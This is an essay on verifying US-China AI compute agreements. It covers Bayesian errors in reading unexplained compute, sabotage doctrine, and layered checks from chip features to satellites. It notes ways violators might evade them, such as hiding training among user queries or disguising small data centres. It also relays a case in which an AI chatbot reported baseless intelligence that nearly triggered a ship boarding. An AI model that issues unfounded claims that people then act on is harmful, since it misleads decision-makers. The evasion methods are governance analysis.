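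Observers can miss violators among friends and wrongly accuse innocent rivals. Among 1,000 friendly holders, 18 of the 20 violators would have unexplained compute, but so would 686 innocent holders. An observer who dismisses this evidence in every case will usually be right but will miss every violator. Among 100 rivals, 27 violators and 49 innocent holders would have unexplained compute. An observer who treats all 76 as violators will be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them.

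### What a misreading could set off

Such errors would be most dangerous if governments acted on them with force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), an influential paper, argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it produce an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance or escape control. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the fear of sabotage would discourage reckless projects. It regards a treaty to pause AI as "toothless" without a way to verify it, and predicts that a secret American project in the desert would be visible to satellites and provoke China to act.

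An advantage of the idea is that it doesn't require trust. But in nuclear deterrence, retaliation follows an attack, which is fairly hard to mistake for something else. Here the trigger would be one government's opinion of what another is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that the standoff is stable only while governments can see into each other's projects and sabotage them. They can probably do both while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that need could change.

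Governments would need to see the purpose of each other's compute as well as its size. If a government sabotaged every rival with unexplained compute, a violator would face a 90% chance of sabotage and an innocent rival a 70% chance. Restraint would make a rival only slightly safer, so the threat would hardly deter anyone.

Weak evidence could also be enough to make a government act. Suppose a rival's bid for dominance would do 1,000 units of harm and sabotaging the rival would do 320, mostly through the risk of war. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is making such a bid, the expected harm from the bid is 300 units and the government should hold back. Discovering unexplained compute raises the estimate to about 36% and the expected harm to about 355 units, so the government should now carry out the sabotage, even though most innocent rivals would also have unexplained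 compute. The rival would be unlikely to accept this without responding, as Iran's response to the 2021 explosion at Natanz suggests.

A near miss in 2026 suggests how this might happen. During the war with Iran, analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, and it reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays this account from CNN, which cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. A claim that a data centre is building something dangerous would be much harder to recheck in the time available than this claim about a ship's cargo.

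### Deciding in advance what counts

One remedy is for states to agree on what would trigger a response before anyone knows which of them it will implicate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size beforehand and ban large runs that nobody had declared or monitored. They would also settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one. The agreement would limit surprise rather than capability, so neither side would have to stop developing AI. It would also supply the missing prohibited act, because a government could check whether a run was declared without having to decide whether the model is evil.

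The same trigger could apply to every holder of surplus compute, but choosing it would be a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismologists. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

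Washington and Beijing already disagree over who should make a similar judgment. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. According to Huxiu, the two governments had not settled who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China objected to letting one side define it. If only one government could interpret the trigger, its prior beliefs about the other would again influence the judgment.

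A second remedy is to make holders account for the compute they have. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that companies and cloud providers confidentially declare which large clusters they own and how they use them, and that a verifier check that the declarations are accurate and complete. Some declared uses would be too implausible to accept without further explanation, such as an AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation.

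This duty helps because innocent holders can usually meet it. Suppose that, after an investigation, 60% of violators and 5% of innocent holders still have a gap they cannot explain. The likelihood ratio is now 12. An unexplained gap would raise the estimates in the earlier example from 2.6% to 24% for the friend and from 36% to 87% for the rival, while a satisfactory explanation would lower them to about 1% and 19%.

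Inspectors could never account for all of a country's compute use. If China has about two million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for all but 5% of their use, the use of 100,000 would be unexplained. Those could reach the lowest proposed limit in seven hours and the highest in about ten months. The same 5% of American compute would be seven to nine times as much, so Beijing would be uncertain about far more American compute than Washington would be about Chinese compute.

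Declarations would also reveal business plans and, more worryingly, the locations of data centres. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use such a list to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Those two powers could each survive a first strike and retaliate, so their example is less reassuring for a holder in Iran's position, or for anyone who expects rivals to sabotage AI projects as a matter of policy.

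### Checking what the chips are doing

A declaration is only useful if someone can test it. A company that declares it trained a certain model on certain data could hand over copies of the model saved at different points in training. The verifier would pick a few stretches of the training at random and rerun them on trusted chips to check whether each saved copy leads to the next. These chips could report only "pass" or "fail", so that the model stayed secret. The verifier would then use power readings to estimate how much work the company's chips had done in total, and compare that with the work the company had declared.

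Each step has a weakness. A company might fake the saved copies, and power readings are imprecise. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They identify six layers, and the table adds satellite images, which they treat as a supplement.

| Check | What it could detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
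| **Security features inside chips** | False accounts of how a model was made; undeclared work on known chips | Limited versions exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| **Taps on the links between chips** | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Best versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Power and other sensors** | More work than the holder declared | Needs new analysis methods and perhaps millions of sensors |
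| **Whistleblower programmes** | Anything that staff know about, including hidden sites | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| **Interviews with staff** | Accounts that contradict each other or the declaration | Could start soon; skilled liars might pass |
| **National intelligence** | Any kind of violation, without the holder's consent | In use already; other countries cannot easily check the results |
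| **Satellite images** | Large undeclared data centres | In use already; misses small or disguised sites |

The technical layers offer the most detail but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could circumvent them until engineers made substantial progress. Retrofitting the on-chip features might require replacing the chips, which they estimated would cost $120 billion for four million H100s.

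Recent research addresses parts of the problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from one Nvidia H200 to test whether the current a chip draws matches its declared work. The recordings included training hidden among responses to users, which is how a violator would try to cheat, but a test on one chip does not show that the method would work on 100,000 in a hostile country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate or molecular simulation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data entering and leaving a data centre, which would remove the need to trust the chips, but it does not try to find undeclared data centres.

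Hidden sites are probably the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size the cooling looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If the owner disguises the site, even 100,000 might escape notice. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, but around a million would still be untraced.

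How serious a hidden site would be depends on where the limit is set, and nobody has agreed on one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the highest proposed limit and three days to reach the lowest. A higher limit would be much easier to verify, but it might permit what the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development, proposed the lowest limit. They would also monitor clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s.

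People may be the best source of evidence for now. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's first Gemini model and 287 to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. But AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so a future violator may need far fewer people. Informants are also less likely to come forward in an authoritarian state, so a whistleblower programme with identical rules everywhere would expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

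### Could rivals inspect each other?

Argentina and Brazil solved a similar problem by inspecting each other's nuclear plants. Mutual inspection would have the same attraction for Washington and Beijing, because each has the expertise to understand what it sees and a strong motive not to overlook anything. Under Daley's proposal, a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for access when something looked wrong.

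Argentina and Brazil, however, were more evenly matched than the United States and China, since the United States has several times China's compute. Daley thinks a leader has little reason to join a reciprocal inspection scheme if it believes a lead in AI could become permanent, because giving warning would sacrifice part of that lead. Reciprocal inspection becomes more attractive if both governments expect any lead to be brief and a surprise to be damaging.

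Secrecy is the other obstacle, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure gets worse over time. Daley argues that better AI would help inspectors detect cheating but also help them extract military and commercial secrets from the same records. An arrangement that is safe to accept one year might therefore become unsafe the next.

Diplomacy is nowhere near this stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that the talks would be vulnerable to doubts about each side's intentions and about access and verification. Washington kept its chip controls off the agenda in September. Researchers are slightly ahead of governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published in November by a group of Chinese and Western scholars, describes three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments, based on oversight, technical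 proof and infrastructure. It notes that the methods vary in maturity and still need testing. A joint trial on a small cluster containing no secrets would be a sensible start, because engineers from both countries could try to cheat and find out whether the cheating was detected.

### Lighter checks for allies, or the same for everyone?

Even if the methods worked, governments would still have to decide whether to use them on their friends. Some American partners are already organising around a common rival instead. In November 2026 the United States and eight other governments agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. It would be natural for such a group to trust its members and reserve the intrusive checks for outsiders.

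There is a reasonable case for scrutinizing allies less than rivals. If only 2% of allies are violators, most alarms about them will be false. In the example above, about three in four allies with an unexplained gap are innocent. Inspectors are scarce, so spending as much effort on Japan as on China would leave less for China, which is more likely to be cheating. Every inspection also exposes secrets, and Washington can cut an ally off from new chips if it later finds that the ally cheated.

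The case for equal checks is stronger for compute than it was for plutonium because chips can be used remotely. A company in one country can run a forbidden project on chips in another without the second country's government knowing, so a lightly checked ally would be an obvious place to rent them. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of compute.

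Exempting allies would also leave out most of the world's compute, because most of it is in the United States. Closely inspecting only America's rivals would cover perhaps a tenth of it, and China would have no reason to join such a scheme. Allies can also become rivals, as Iran did after its revolution. Chips age faster than reactors, which limits that danger, but a former ally would still have the people who learned to use them.

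An AI inspectorate could keep the useful part of the argument for lighter checks by tailoring its visits as the IAEA does, without regard to alliances. Every large holder of compute would face the same trigger for scrutiny and the same questions, and would get fewer visits if it kept accurate records and answered promptly. An unexplained gap would lead first to a request for clarification, then to a closer look at the site and, in an extreme case, to a temporary shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest roughly this sequence for ambiguous findings. It suits allies, because most alarms about them will be false, and it gives a rival several chances to clear itself before anyone considers sabotage.

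Even with a common test, observers with different priors would reach different estimates. The test can only ensure that the same result counts as much against an ally as against a rival.

Using one test for allies and rivals would also show how innocent holders of surplus compute behave, which nobody knows yet. If the United States refused to open its own data centres to a Chinese inspector, it would probably be protecting secrets rather than hiding a forbidden project. American officials would then have good evidence that innocent governments refuse inspection, and they would have to treat a Chinese refusal as a much weaker sign of guilt.
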